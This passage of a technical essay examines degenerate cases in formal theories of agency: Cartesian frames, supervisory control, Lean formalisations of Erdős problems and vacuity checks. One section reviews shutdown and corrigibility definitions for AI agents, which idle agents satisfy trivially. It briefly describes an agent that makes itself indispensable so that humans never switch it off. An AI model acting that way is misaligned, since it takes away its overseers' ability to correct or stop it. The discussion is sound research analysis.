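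The theory has several clauses that can exclude this solution. One requires the supervisor to be nonblocking, which means the plant can always go on to complete a task. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* gives the example of a supervisor that allows repairs until a machine has broken down n times and then allows only dismantling. It meets its specification but blocks, because a dismantled machine can't complete anything. If the designer counted "dismantled" as a completed state, the same supervisor would be nonblocking. Similarly, if the starting state counts as completed, a supervisor that never lets the machine start is nonblocking.

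A stronger clause requires the least restrictive supervisor that meets the specification. *Secure Recovery Procedure for Manufacturing Systems using Synchronizing Automata and Supervisory Control* (2020) states the control problem this way. A supervisor that disables everything then qualifies only if nothing else is safe. For plants that run forever, *Supervisor Localization of Discrete-Event Systems with Infinite Behavior* (2017) treats safety separately from liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. Its supervisors for liveness must never halt the plant.

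In *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, Reniers and Cai (2024) let the supervisor also force certain events to happen before an uncontrollable one can. If the supervisor can force the running machine to stop before it breaks, it can meet the requirement that was impossible before. But it has to act to do so, and disabling everything is therefore no longer the safest choice. Reniers and Cai prove that a least restrictive nonblocking supervisor still exists and give an algorithm to compute it.

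### Agents that shut down at once

Definitions of safe shutdown for AI systems have the same kind of trivial solution. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it reaches a shutdown state, and acknowledges that this includes a "suicidal" agent that goes there immediately. "The system shuts down when someone presses the button" is also vacuously true if nobody can reach the button.

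*Human Control* (2023) proposes a stricter definition. The agent must obey requests to shut down, make sure the human is vigilant enough to request shutdown when needed, and be able to shut down without causing harm. But a human who always requests shutdown counts as vigilant, so an agent that starts, receives a request and stops can meet all three conditions. The paper also describes the opposite problem, in which an agent makes itself so indispensable that a vigilant human never has reason to switch it off.

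*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the idle solution easier to reach. An earlier definition by Elliott Thornley required that agents neither prevent nor cause a shutdown button to be pressed. The newer paper drops the requirement not to cause it, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down. An agent that constantly asks for shutdown therefore passes. The paper also applies its requirements only in a specified set of circumstances, so if that set is empty, every agent passes.

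Measures of low impact behave similarly if they compare the result of an action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Doing nothing then has no impact by definition, and neither does any action by an agent that can't affect the world.

Some definitions add a clause about what the agent does before shutdown. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) requires the agent to act, until someone presses the button, almost as it would have acted without the shutdown mechanism. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* requires that the agent have no incentive to shut itself down. The 2019 clause excludes an idle agent only if the agent without the shutdown mechanism would have done something. If the original reward was constant, doing nothing was already optimal, and the idle agent again satisfies the definition.

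### Is the verdict a mistake?

A definition meant to determine whether a system will resist shutdown or seize resources should classify a stone as safe, since a stone will do neither. Classifying it as unsafe would make the definition worse, because a safe system could then count as unsafe after losing abilities. Engineers would also lose a simple test of whether a requirement is achievable, which is to check whether it holds when the supervisor disables everything.

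Counting an idle system as safe causes trouble when someone uses the definition to choose or train a system, since doing nothing is often the easiest way to get a perfect score. Adding a separate requirement of usefulness solves this better than changing the definition of safety, because people can then see how much usefulness they lose for each gain in safety. Minimal restrictiveness is such a requirement, although it only gives the plant as much freedom as possible and doesn't guarantee that the plant does anything useful.

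The verdict is sometimes wrong even about safety. A self-driving car that switches itself off in the fast lane doesn't resist shutdown, but it endangers everyone behind it. This is why *Human Control* requires that shutting down be harmless, and why a supervisor that can force events may have to do so.

The constant reward needs a different answer, because an agent with no preferences isn't necessarily idle. The disconnected program is harmless while the wire stays cut, whatever its goal, but a cleaning robot with a constant proxy can still do everything it could do before, and nothing in the proxy discourages it from doing damage. Adding a reward of just 0.001 for cleaning the attic is also enough to make the proxy hackable.

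## Finding degenerate cases with proof assistants and vacuity checks

A missing condition is easy to add, but readers often don't notice it because they check the proof against an example, which is almost never empty. Very short proofs make the problem worse. One post in the Cartesian frames series has more than fifteen claims whose entire proof is the word "Trivial". One of these claims, about assuming away some of the environments, originally related two frames in the wrong order.

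AI reviewers miss gaps too. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a mathematical paper that several AI reviewers had independently checked. When its author asked the AI model GPT-5.6-Sol to rewrite the paper in Lean, gaps turned up in the arguments for sizes three and four by the second day, and the model then repaired them.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its core, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. To apply "this holds in every environment" to one environment, the writer has to name it and prove that it belongs to E, the set of environments. If E might be empty, the writer can't do this without assuming that E has at least one member, so the proof stops at the line that needs that assumption.

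### Kumar's formalisation of Cartesian frames

Ramana Kumar proved results from the Cartesian frames series in a HOL prover, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, an earlier paper by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, used a prover to show that the rules of HOL Light, one such system, never lead from true statements to false ones. Kumar and other readers left corrections below posts ranging from the early results on control to the eight definitions of observing. The errors they corrected include typos, missing nonemptiness conditions and real mistakes.

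Most of the slips are harmless, such as an index 1 that should be a 2, but one changed a theorem. *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors* (Garrabrant, 2020) studies sums of frames from which some environments have been removed. One claim should have been that if we replace two frames with equivalent ones, we can still build an equivalent sub-sum. Kumar noticed that the claim lacked the prime marks that distinguish the new frames from the old. Garrabrant replied that the proof was right but the printed claim was trivial, since the original sub-sum already satisfied it. Because the printed claim was true, a proof assistant would have accepted it.

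Another claim, that externalising a question leaves the frame unchanged if the agent's choice never affects the answer, was missing a nonemptiness condition. The agent must have at least one option, because externalising turns an agent without options into ⊤. The two failures among the eight definitions, for an empty world set and for the null frame, are of the same kind.

Garrabrant caught some of these cases without help. A proof in *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* identifies each environment by a pair of functions, each defined on a different set. If both sets are empty, every environment gives the same pair of empty functions, so the pair no longer identifies the environment. Garrabrant calls this case degenerate, sets it aside, and settles it at the end using the equation null ⊗ null = 0. Two posts later, the same equation makes a definition of observing fail for null, but Garrabrant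 overlooks this in the proof there.

The real mistakes also affect ordinary agents. One was the claim that the sum of two frames controls only what one of them controls. Another was in the proof about the eight definitions, where an argument started from the stronger assuming definition instead of the additive definition, so nothing was derived from the additive definition.

A third step was the claim that assuming "S₁ or S₂" gives a frame isomorphic to the product of the frames from assuming each separately. If the agent has two options, the frame for "S₁ or S₂" has two options and the product has 2 × 2 = 4, so they can't be isomorphic. The counts agree when the agent has one option or none, so checking only those cases would have missed the error. Kumar proved, with help from Rohin Shah, that the two frames are equivalent when S₁ and S₂ don't overlap and the agent observes both.

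These benefits come from completing the formal proof. Baston and Capretta's *Game Forms for Coalition Effectivity Functions* outlines a plan to formalise Pauly's theorem but still states the theorem for all playable effectivity functions.

### Nonempty types and division by zero

A proof assistant can also hide degenerate cases. In HOL, every variable has a type, and every type has at least one member. So if a property holds for all members of a type, it holds for at least one, as in Aristotle's logic. If we represent the possible worlds by a type, we can't state the case with no worlds. To include that case, we can represent the worlds as a set of members of a type, because such a set may be empty.

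Lean allows empty types, but its functions have to return a value for every input of the right type. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, give the examples 2/0 = 0, √−1 = 0 and, for natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. Lean's mathematical library also sets the least upper bound and greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers to 0. These conventions save people from proving that a divisor isn't zero every time they write a fraction. They also change several cases from earlier sections:

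| Quantity | Usual value | Value with Lean's real numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Best guarantee with no options** | −∞ | 0 |
| **What an option guarantees with no environments** | +∞ | 0 |
| **P(heads \| load) if the agent is certain not to load the coin** | undefined | 0 |
| **Error bound for agents with goals of depth 1** | undefined | 0 |

Suppose an agent has no options, and we give it one that guarantees −5. Its best guarantee should rise from −∞ to −5, but in Lean it falls from 0 to −5. The claim that extra options never lower an agent's best guarantee is then false.

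In Pruss's coin example, the ratio for tails is also 0, so loading the coin has an expected value of 0 × $5 + 0 × $1 = $0. Leaving the coin fair is worth $3, so the agent correctly leaves it fair. But the agent chooses wrongly if the coin instead costs it $1 on heads and $5 on tails. Leaving the coin fair is then worth −$3 and loading it is actually worth −$4, but the formula still gives $0 for loading, so the agent loads it.

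The last row concerns the theorem of Richens and colleagues that an agent's choices reveal the probabilities in its environment. For goals of depth 1, an error bound of 0 would mean that the choices reveal every probability exactly, but they may reveal very little. That version of the theorem can't be proved, so a formalisation would expose the missing condition. In the original coin example, by contrast, the default value gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

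### Proofs of the wrong statement

*Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026), which presents a proof by an AI system called AxiomProver, points out that a formal proof leaves open whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. The paper therefore prints the statement and explains it. For example, the division sign rounds down because Lean divides natural numbers that way, and this is what the mathematicians want here.

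Mathematicians have long relied on each other to interpret loosely worded problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose the most sensible version when Erdős's wording was ambiguous (Quanta Magazine, 2026). An AI prover tries to prove the statement as given, so it may find an easy case that people had excluded without saying so.

This happened in November 2025 with Erdős Problem 124, which Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved within hours. The problem starts with several bases d₁, …, dᵣ for which the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1. It asks whether every sufficiently large number is a sum of powers of these bases, using each power at most once. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In order, their powers are

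1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, …

with one 1 for each base. No power exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. If we can already make every number up to some sum s, a further power of at most s + 1 lets us continue without a gap. We can therefore make every number, and the same argument works for any bases that meet the condition.

The argument depends on the 1s, which are the zeroth powers of the bases. A harder version of the problem excludes them, and the argument then fails because we can't make 1, 2, 5 or 6 from 3, 4 and 7. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explains that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known result, but nobody had noticed this before Aristotle's proof. On Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean users, Bloom confirmed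 that the proof is correct and that Erdős did ask the version it proves in at least one place.

The formal statement came from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open problems. The statement at first also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof didn't need. Contributors have corrected 291 statements in the collection that didn't match the intended problem. About 83% of these errors were made in translating a clear statement into Lean. Some of the others came from unwritten conventions, such as excluding trivial cases without saying so.

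Erdős Problem 978 shows how many such conventions a short question can contain. The problem is whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values f(n) that are (k − 2)-power-free, meaning not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. If k = 2, this power is 1, which divides everything, so no value qualifies. If k = 3, only the values 1 and −1 qualify, and a cubic takes those only finitely often. For larger k, the (k − 2)th power of some prime might still divide every value of f. After several attempts to formalise the problem, its statement now excludes all these cases.

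An AI proof can also draw attention to ambiguous wording. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the AI system Aristotle first proved one reading of a vaguely worded problem, but readers weren't sure it was the intended one. Two days later, Aristotle produced a proof that people accepted as a full solution. *h1* (2026) reports proofs of eight statements from *Formal Conjectures*, two of which had to be corrected before the system proved them. One of those two measured a graph, although the conjecture was about the graph's complement.

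Collections used to test AI provers have the same problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems, counting different versions of the same collection separately. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of them a program could certify the fault, for example with a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other. One problem was to find the smallest period of a sequence, and its formal version included the assumption that no smaller number was a period. Those smaller numbers included 0, which always counts as a period because shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No sequence could meet the assumption, so any conclusion could be proved from it.

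Provers can help find these faults. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and the people who inspect its results mostly find badly formalised statements. The collection also contains 2,144 test statements, which are simple facts that should be true if the definitions are right.

*OpenFrontiers* (2026) tests its yes-or-no problems by running automatic provers on both possible answers. A quick proof of the wrong answer to a solved problem would show that the formal statement is faulty. The provers settled none of its 200 statements, which is reassuring but limited evidence, since 22 of them had needed repairs during review.

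### Testing whether a property holds for the wrong reason

Hardware engineers developed a systematic test for vacuous truth in the 1990s. They use model checkers, programs that explore every possible behaviour of a system to determine whether it has a given property. When the property fails, the model checker returns a behaviour that violates it, but traditionally it provides no further information when the property holds.

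Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh at IBM pointed out in 1997 that a property may hold vacuously, that is, for a trivial reason. In their experience, about 20% of properties passed vacuously when engineers first checked a new hardware design, and every vacuous pass revealed a real problem in the design, the property or the model of the environment.

Their standard kind of example is "every request is eventually granted", which is true of any system that never receives a request. The test works like this:

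1. Check the original property. If it fails, the model checker returns a counterexample and we can stop.
2. Replace "is eventually granted" with "false". The property now means that no request ever occurs.
3. Check the new property. If it holds, the original was vacuously true. If it fails, the counterexample is a behaviour with a request in it, and the system must eventually grant that request because the original property holds. The engineer can look at this behaviour to see the property at work.
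4. Replace "request" with "true" in the original property. It now means that at every moment, there is still a grant to come. If this holds, the requests make no difference.

| System | Every request is eventually granted | No request ever occurs | A grant is always still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| **grants only what is requested** | yes | no | no |
| **same system with the request wire cut** | yes | yes | no |
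| **grants on a timer** | yes | no | yes |

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the test to a more expressive logic of time in 1999. They also explained why trying only "true" and "false" is enough. Replacing "is eventually granted" with "false" makes the property as hard to satisfy as possible. If the property still holds, it would hold with any other replacement.

We can apply the same test to definitions of agency. If we replace "a·e ∈ S" with "false" in the definition of ensuring, the condition holds only when the agent has at least one option and there are no environments. This is equivalent to asking whether the agent ensures ∅, which is how we recognised ⊤. If we replace the requirement that the worlds match with "false" in the definition of observing, the condition holds only for frames with no options or no environments, including 0 and null.

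The test misses the bystander, which has one option and at least one environment but observes every set. To detect that case, we have to replace S itself. The bystander passes with any other set, so the result doesn't depend on S.

### Systems that break their own assumptions

In reactive synthesis, a program builds a system from a specification, or determines that no system can meet it. The specification usually has the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system does what we require". A system can satisfy such a specification by making the assumption false.

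Suppose a controller has to keep publishing summaries of a sensor's readings. The designer assumes that the sensor transmits only after the controller signals that it is ready, and that it keeps transmitting forever. If the controller never signals, the sensor must either transmit without the signal or stay silent, and both violate the assumption. The controller therefore meets its specification without publishing anything.

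A model checker would find this by the method above, but only after someone had built the controller. We can detect the problem earlier by replacing the requirement with "false" and rerunning the synthesis. If the synthesizer still finds a system, that system can break the assumption whatever the environment does, so the real requirement may have no effect.

Adding more requirements after the "then" doesn't help, because the controller can ignore those too. Requiring the ready signal unconditionally helps because that requirement applies even when the assumption is false. In 2019, Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck proposed the more general condition that the system must always leave the environment a way to satisfy the assumption. The silent controller violates this condition from the start.

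### Forty-five frames to check by hand

A theorist can find many degenerate cases without a computer by evaluating every definition on all frames with at most two options, two environments and two worlds. There are 45 such frames if we count every way of filling in their matrices. Five have no worlds, nine have one and 31 have two.

If we delete duplicate rows and columns and ignore their order, only ten frames with two worlds remain. They include all five of the smallest frames listed in *Cartesian Frames Definitions*. The table shows what their agents can do with the set {x} when the worlds are x and y. Each row of a matrix is an option, and semicolons separate the rows.

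| Frame | Ensures {x} | Controls {x} | Observes {x} |
|---|---|---|---|
| **null** | no | no | yes |
| **0** | no | no | yes |
| **⊤** | yes | yes | yes |
| **x** | yes | no | yes |
| **y** | no | no | yes |
| **x y** (the frame 1) | no | no | yes |
| **x ; y** (the frame ⊥) | yes | yes | no |
| **x y ; y x** | no | no | no |
| **x x ; x y** | yes | no | no |
| **y y ; y x** | no | no | no |

Only ⊤ has a "yes" for both controlling and observing, so the table shows the exact exception to the theorem that no agent does both. To test a claim about sums or teams, we can check all 55 pairs of these frames, including each frame paired with itself. The pair x and null shows the exception for sums with null, and the pair x and y, whose sum is ⊥, disproves the deleted claim about control.

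Claims about the exact number of options need the full list of 45, because deleting duplicates changes that number. The frames with no worlds are also worth the effort because they show that two definitions of observing differ.

The procedure can't find errors that appear only in larger sets. The counterexample to Pauly's theorem has infinitely many outcomes, and some conditions on coalitions fail only with three players. The procedure can also suggest false generalizations. In the table, every agent that observes {x} has no options, has no environments, or is a bystander, so all 45 frames fit the conjecture that an agent whose choices matter can observe only ∅ and W. The umbrella agent who looks outside before deciding is a counterexample.

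The smallest agent that can observe a set while having a choice that matters both inside and outside it has four options and four worlds, because it needs an option for each combination of choices. The check should therefore also include at least one ordinary example in which the agent does what the definition is meant to describe.

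## Nonemptiness assumptions, escape clauses and other repairs compared

Checking small frames can show that a theorem fails in a degenerate case, but not what to do about it. Theorists have six main repairs:

1. Assume throughout the theory that the relevant sets are nonempty.
2. Exclude exactly the failing cases from each theorem.
3. Add an escape clause to the definition, such as "or the agent has no options".
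4. Redefine the concept so that the case comes out right.
5. Give an awkward quantity a conventional value, as Lean does when it sets 2/0 to 0.
6. Change the case slightly so that it is no longer degenerate, then take a limit.

A good repair makes the theorem true and gives a sensible verdict on the degenerate case. It also ensures that the theory's operations still produce objects the theory allows, and that later proofs don't have to keep returning to that case.

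### One problem, six repairs

The repairs are meant to save the theorem that all eight definitions of observing are equivalent. We can compare the repairs by asking whether an agent with no options observes a question with at least two answers. Such an agent has either the frame 0 or the null frame, up to duplicates. Without the escape clauses, 0 observes the question under six of the definitions, and null observes it under five. Neither frame observes it under the two internalising-externalising definitions, and null also doesn't under the constructive multiplicative definition.

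**Requiring nonemptiness**, so that every frame has at least one option and one environment, excludes 0, null and ⊤. But the definitions then give different results for an ordinary agent. The umbrella agent who looks outside observes the weather. If we add snow as an answer that never occurs, the agent still observes the weather under the conditional policies definition. The additive definition, however, needs a frame without worlds, such as ⊤, as the factor for snow, and the requirement forbids such frames. We could save the theorem that the definitions are equivalent by considering only answers that can occur, but that is a further assumption.

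One repair is to **exclude the failing cases**. The theorem "if the agent has at least one option, the eight definitions are equivalent" is true and excludes no more than it must. But it leaves open whether an agent without options observes anything, because the answer depends on which definition we choose. Anyone who switches between definitions in a later proof also has to check that the agent has an option.

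We can add an escape clause, "or the agent has no options", to the three definitions that need it. All eight definitions then count an agent without options as observing every question. Later proofs have to treat such agents as a separate case, which usually takes one line. The theorem would also be true if all eight definitions instead began with "the agent has at least one option, and", because they would then agree that an agent without options observes nothing.

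The best reason to prefer the first clause comes from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, which describes observing as a closure property of the set of options. For any two options in the set, their mixture must also be in it. Suppose the agent who looks outside could make either of two commitments:

- Carrying the umbrella if it rains leaves "always carry" and "carry only in rain".
- Leaving the umbrella at home if it rains leaves "never carry" and "carry only in sun".

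The agent still observes rain after either commitment. Once we delete duplicates, if two sets of options for the same environments are both closed in this way, the set of options they share is also closed. The two commitments share no options, so that set is empty. If the empty set counts as closed, the rule has no exceptions, just as the rules of supervisory control are simpler when the empty set counts as controllable. Excluding the empty set would create an exception here, and another to the rule that every agent observes W.

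We could redefine observing to also require that the agent's choice make a difference under each answer. An agent without options would then observe nothing under all eight definitions, but we could no longer combine observations freely.

We could also redefine an operation. In *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*, Garrabrant introduces versions of the sum and the tensor product that can delete spurious environments. For example, suppose Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma. The sum of an Alice who always cooperates and an Alice who always defects has four environments, because Bob's act may depend on which Alice plays. The original game has only two, and a sub-sum can keep just those.

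The team of null with itself has one environment, the empty morphism, which the new tensor product can delete. This leaves null, so null would satisfy the constructive multiplicative definition without an escape clause. The internalising-externalising definitions would still need their escape clauses.

Those two definitions fail because externalising a question turns 0 into ⊤. We could **assign a conventional value** by stipulating that it turns 0 into 0. But internalising the question turns 0, null and ⊤ all into 0, so only one of the three can return to itself, whatever value we choose for externalising 0. The new convention would make that one 0 instead of ⊤, so ⊤ would no longer observe the question. The escape clause avoids this because it applies to the original frame, before internalising removes the differences between the three.

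One possible repair is to give the agent extra options that it can use only with probability ε, then let ε approach zero. This limit has no unique value, because what the agent observes depends on which options we add, regardless of ε. If we add only the option of carrying the umbrella, the agent observes every question. If we add the options of carrying it and leaving it at home, the agent doesn't observe the weather. If we add all four policies, it does.

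Limits work better when the quantity we want stays constant as we approach the limit. In Pruss's coin example, the probability of heads given that the agent loads the coin is 1/4 for every positive probability of loading it, so 1/4 is the natural limit. Even then, as with exploration, what happens when an agent takes an act by chance may differ from what happens when it chooses the act.

| Repair | Are the eight definitions equivalent? | Do operations stay within the theory? | Does an agent without options observe the question? | What must later proofs do? |
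|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assume nonemptiness** | only if every answer can occur | no | the theory has no such agent | show that every new set is nonempty |
| **Exclude the failing cases** | yes, if the agent has an option | yes | depends on the definition | check for an option before switching definitions |
| **Add an escape clause** | yes | yes | yes | treat agents without options separately |
| **Require a choice that matters** | yes | yes | no | avoid combining observations |
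| **Stipulate that externalising 0 gives 0** | no | yes | 0 does, but null depends on the definition | make an exception for ⊤ |
| **Take a limit** | yes for every positive ε, but not settled at zero | yes | depends on the options added | justify the added options |

### Ordinary agents with an impossible team

The main argument against banning empty sets is that operations on ordinary agents produce them. Suppose two agents can each pick the world alone, so both have the frame ⊥. If the worlds are x and y, each agent has two options and one environment, and their team has four options: (x, x), (x, y), (y, x) and (y, y).

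An environment for the team consists of two functions. One assigns an environment of the second agent to each option of the first, and the other does the reverse. Each agent has only one environment, e, so there is only one candidate for each function. Both agents must also end up in the same world, whatever they choose:

a·e = b·e for all a, b ∈ W

In ⊥, w·e = w for every world w, so the condition becomes a = b for all a and b. This is true if there is only one world, but false if there are two or more. The team then has options but no environments, and so

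⊥ ⊗ ⊥ ≃ ⊤

where ≃ means that the frames are equivalent. The options (x, x) and (y, y) are not contradictory by themselves, but an environment has to give a world for every pair, including (x, y).

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* concludes that the tensor product makes sense only for agents that don't overlap. In the post's main example, Jack, Kate and Luke decide by majority vote whether to have a party. As a team, Jack and Kate have four options and face two environments, one for each way Luke can vote. They control whether the party happens, because their two votes are a majority. Kate and Luke also control it as a team.

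Now suppose we join these two teams. Jack and Kate could both vote for the party while Kate and Luke both vote against it, so Kate would have to vote both ways. The combined team has no environments and is equivalent to ⊤. If the theory banned empty sets, this tensor product would be undefined. That might make it clearer that we have counted Kate twice, but whenever a proof combined agents into a team, we would first have to show that they were compatible.

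Ordinary agents can also produce an agent without options. The same post defines a frame C ⊸ D, which we can think of as a football team D with a missing player C. The options of C ⊸ D are the morphisms from C to D. The agent of ⊥ picks the world, while the agent of 1 is a bystander. If there are at least two worlds, there is no morphism from ⊥ to 1, so ⊥ ⊸ 1 has no options. It still has environments, so it is equivalent to 0.

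### Is null a real Cartesian frame?

Garrabrant suggests treating only null as "not a real Cartesian frame", a much weaker restriction than banning every empty set. Sums, products, tensor products and duals of non-null frames are never null. Neither are the frames we get from them by internalising or externalising a question, or by committing to a set of worlds S or assuming it. For example, if there are no environments, every option vacuously ensures S, so committing to S removes none of them.

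Garrabrant and colleagues let an agent commit to any subset of its options, including the empty one. If the agent of ⊤ commits to the empty subset, the result is null. But an ordinary frame can become null this way only after another operation has removed all its environments.

It is also easy to make mistakes when calculating with null. In a comment on *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant answers a reader's conjecture about subagents with a counterexample that assumes null ⊗ null is ⊤ and there is no morphism from 0 to ⊤. The counterexample fails because null ⊗ null has no options, so it can't be ⊤, and because there is a morphism from 0 to every frame.

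Banning null would repair both the theorem about sums and the constructive multiplicative definition, but the escape clauses for 0 and the exception for ⊤ would still be necessary.

### Why logicians leave out the empty domain

Standard logic allows any domain of discourse except the empty one. One of two reasons Quine gives for this in *Quantification and the empty domain* (1954) is that allowing the empty domain would force us to give up useful laws such as "if everything is F, something is F". We lose no laws by allowing small nonempty domains, because a formula that is true under all interpretations in larger domains is also true under all interpretations in a smaller nonempty one.

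We can enlarge a one-element domain by adding copies of its element, but an empty domain has nothing to copy. Similarly, if a claim about Cartesian frames is unaffected by duplicate options and environments, and holds whenever there are at least two of each, then it also holds when there is only one of either, because we can add a duplicate. A frame with one option may make a definition look odd, but only an empty set can make such a claim false. The theorem of Richens and colleagues that requires two actions isn't an exception. Their goals can mention actions, so adding an action can matter even if it has the same effects as another.

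Quine's second reason is that we can easily check whether a formula also holds in the empty domain. We mark every "for all" statement as true and every "there is" statement as false, then work out whether the whole formula is true. An inclusive logic, which allows the empty domain, can therefore be ordinary logic plus this check.

The check also works for Cartesian frames if we apply it to options and environments separately. For example, one claim is that no agent both controls and observes the same set S. If there are options but no environments, every statement about all environments is true, so the agent controls S (it can both ensure and prevent it) and also observes S, and the claim is false. If there are no options, the agent can't ensure S, so the claim is true. This short check finds the exact exceptions, which are ⊤ and the frames equivalent to it.

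Other logicians have built inclusive systems directly. In *Quantification theory and empty individual-domains* (1953), Hailperin notes that in an early system by Andrzej Mostowski, modus ponens (inferring Q from P and "if P, then Q") can lead from valid formulas to an invalid one. Let P be "x is F or x is not F" and Q be "something is F or not F". In the empty domain, x has no possible values, so P and "if P, then Q" are both vacuously valid, but Q is false.

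Hailperin constructs a more elegant system than Mostowski's. Landini, in *Quantification Theory in 8 of Principia Mathematica and the Empty Domain*, shows that a system by Bertrand Russell, like Quine's, needs only a slight modification to include the empty domain. Allowing the empty domain is therefore less difficult than Mostowski's system might suggest.

Inclusive logic differs from free logic, which drops the assumption that every name refers to something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* gives the example of "the ether", the medium that physicists once thought carried light. This name can fail to refer to anything in a domain even if the domain contains many things.

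Quine's case for excluding the empty domain is weaker for theories of agency, because a theorist of agency keeps building new sets of options and environments and may not know in advance whether they are empty, whereas a logician usually chooses a domain at the start and can choose a nonempty one.

### "Too simple to be simple"

Mathematicians often allow a trivial object but exclude it from a particular concept. nLab calls such an object "too simple to be simple" and describes how definitions typically improve. One of its examples is a field, a number system in which we can divide by anything except 0:

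- The naive definition requires every element to have an inverse.
- The classical definition requires every element other than 0 to have an inverse.
- The modern definition also requires that 0 not have an inverse.

The last requirement matters only for the trivial ring, a number system with a single element, in which 0 = 1. There 0 × 0 = 1, so 0 is its own inverse, and the trivial ring is a ring but not a field. Some people deny that it is even a ring, which nLab says "does the exclusion too early". Factored sets follow the same principle, because a one-part partition is still a partition but can't be a factor.

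We could treat control in the same way, by saying that an agent controls S only if it ensures both S and its complement and does not ensure ∅. This would affect only ⊤ and its equivalents, which would control nothing. No agent would then both control and observe the same set.

But the new definition creates an exception to another rule. Under the original definition, if there is a morphism from C to D, then D controls everything that C controls. This would no longer hold for the morphism from the umbrella agent's frame to ⊤. The rule is central to how the theory compares agents, so it is better to keep the original definition and exclude ⊤ from the one theorem.

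### Barring monsters

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples in *Proofs and Refutations*. Its main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra:

vertices − edges + faces = 2

A cube satisfies it, because 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Lakatos distinguishes several responses to such cases:

- **Monster-barring** denies that the hollow cube is a polyhedron.
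- **Exception-barring** limits the formula to a safe class, such as convex polyhedra.
- **Monster-adjustment** reinterprets a counterexample so that it fits. One star-shaped polyhedron gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6 if its faces are pentagrams, but 32 − 90 + 60 = 2 if we count each visible triangle as a face.
- **Lemma-incorporation** finds the step of the proof that fails and makes it a condition of the theorem. A well-known proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat. This doesn't work for the hollow cube, so the theorem should cover only polyhedra that we can flatten in this way.

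Four of Lakatos's responses to counterexamples have parallels in theories of agency. Refusing to treat null as a real frame is monster-barring. Requiring that neither frame in a sum be null is exception-barring, because it excludes some cases in which the theorem holds. Modelling a player who can't act as one whose only strategy is "do nothing" is monster-adjustment. Requiring a nonempty E in the theorem about control and observation is lemma-incorporation, because a specific step of the proof uses an environment. The condition that makes an effectivity function truly playable is another example of lemma-incorporation.

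Lakatos favours lemma-incorporation because it explains why the theorem holds and where it stops holding. But the method requires a proof with steps to examine, and the only proof given for the false claim about what the agent of a sum controls was the word "Trivial".

### When an escape clause hides a wrong definition

The escape clause in the internalising-externalising definitions reflects a discovery about agents without options. Without the clause, the construction fails because internalising a question turns 0, null and ⊤ into the same frame. Most of the other definitions already give the same result as the clause for agents without options. The clause isn't needed for agents with at least one option, because the construction already gives the right result for them.

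Adding "unless the agent has only one option" to the definition stops a bystander from counting as observing everything, but the result returns if we give the bystander a second option identical to the first. The clause also doesn't affect the umbrella agent, which still counts as observing a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. Both results occur because the agent's choice makes no difference, and counting the options doesn't detect this.

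Changing the excluded case slightly is therefore a good way to test an escape clause. If the unwanted result returns when we add a duplicate or an irrelevant detail, the definition itself is probably wrong. The negative condition in stit logic does badly on this test, because it rules out an agent seeing to it that today is Tuesday, but not seeing to it that the agent has an umbrella and today is Tuesday.
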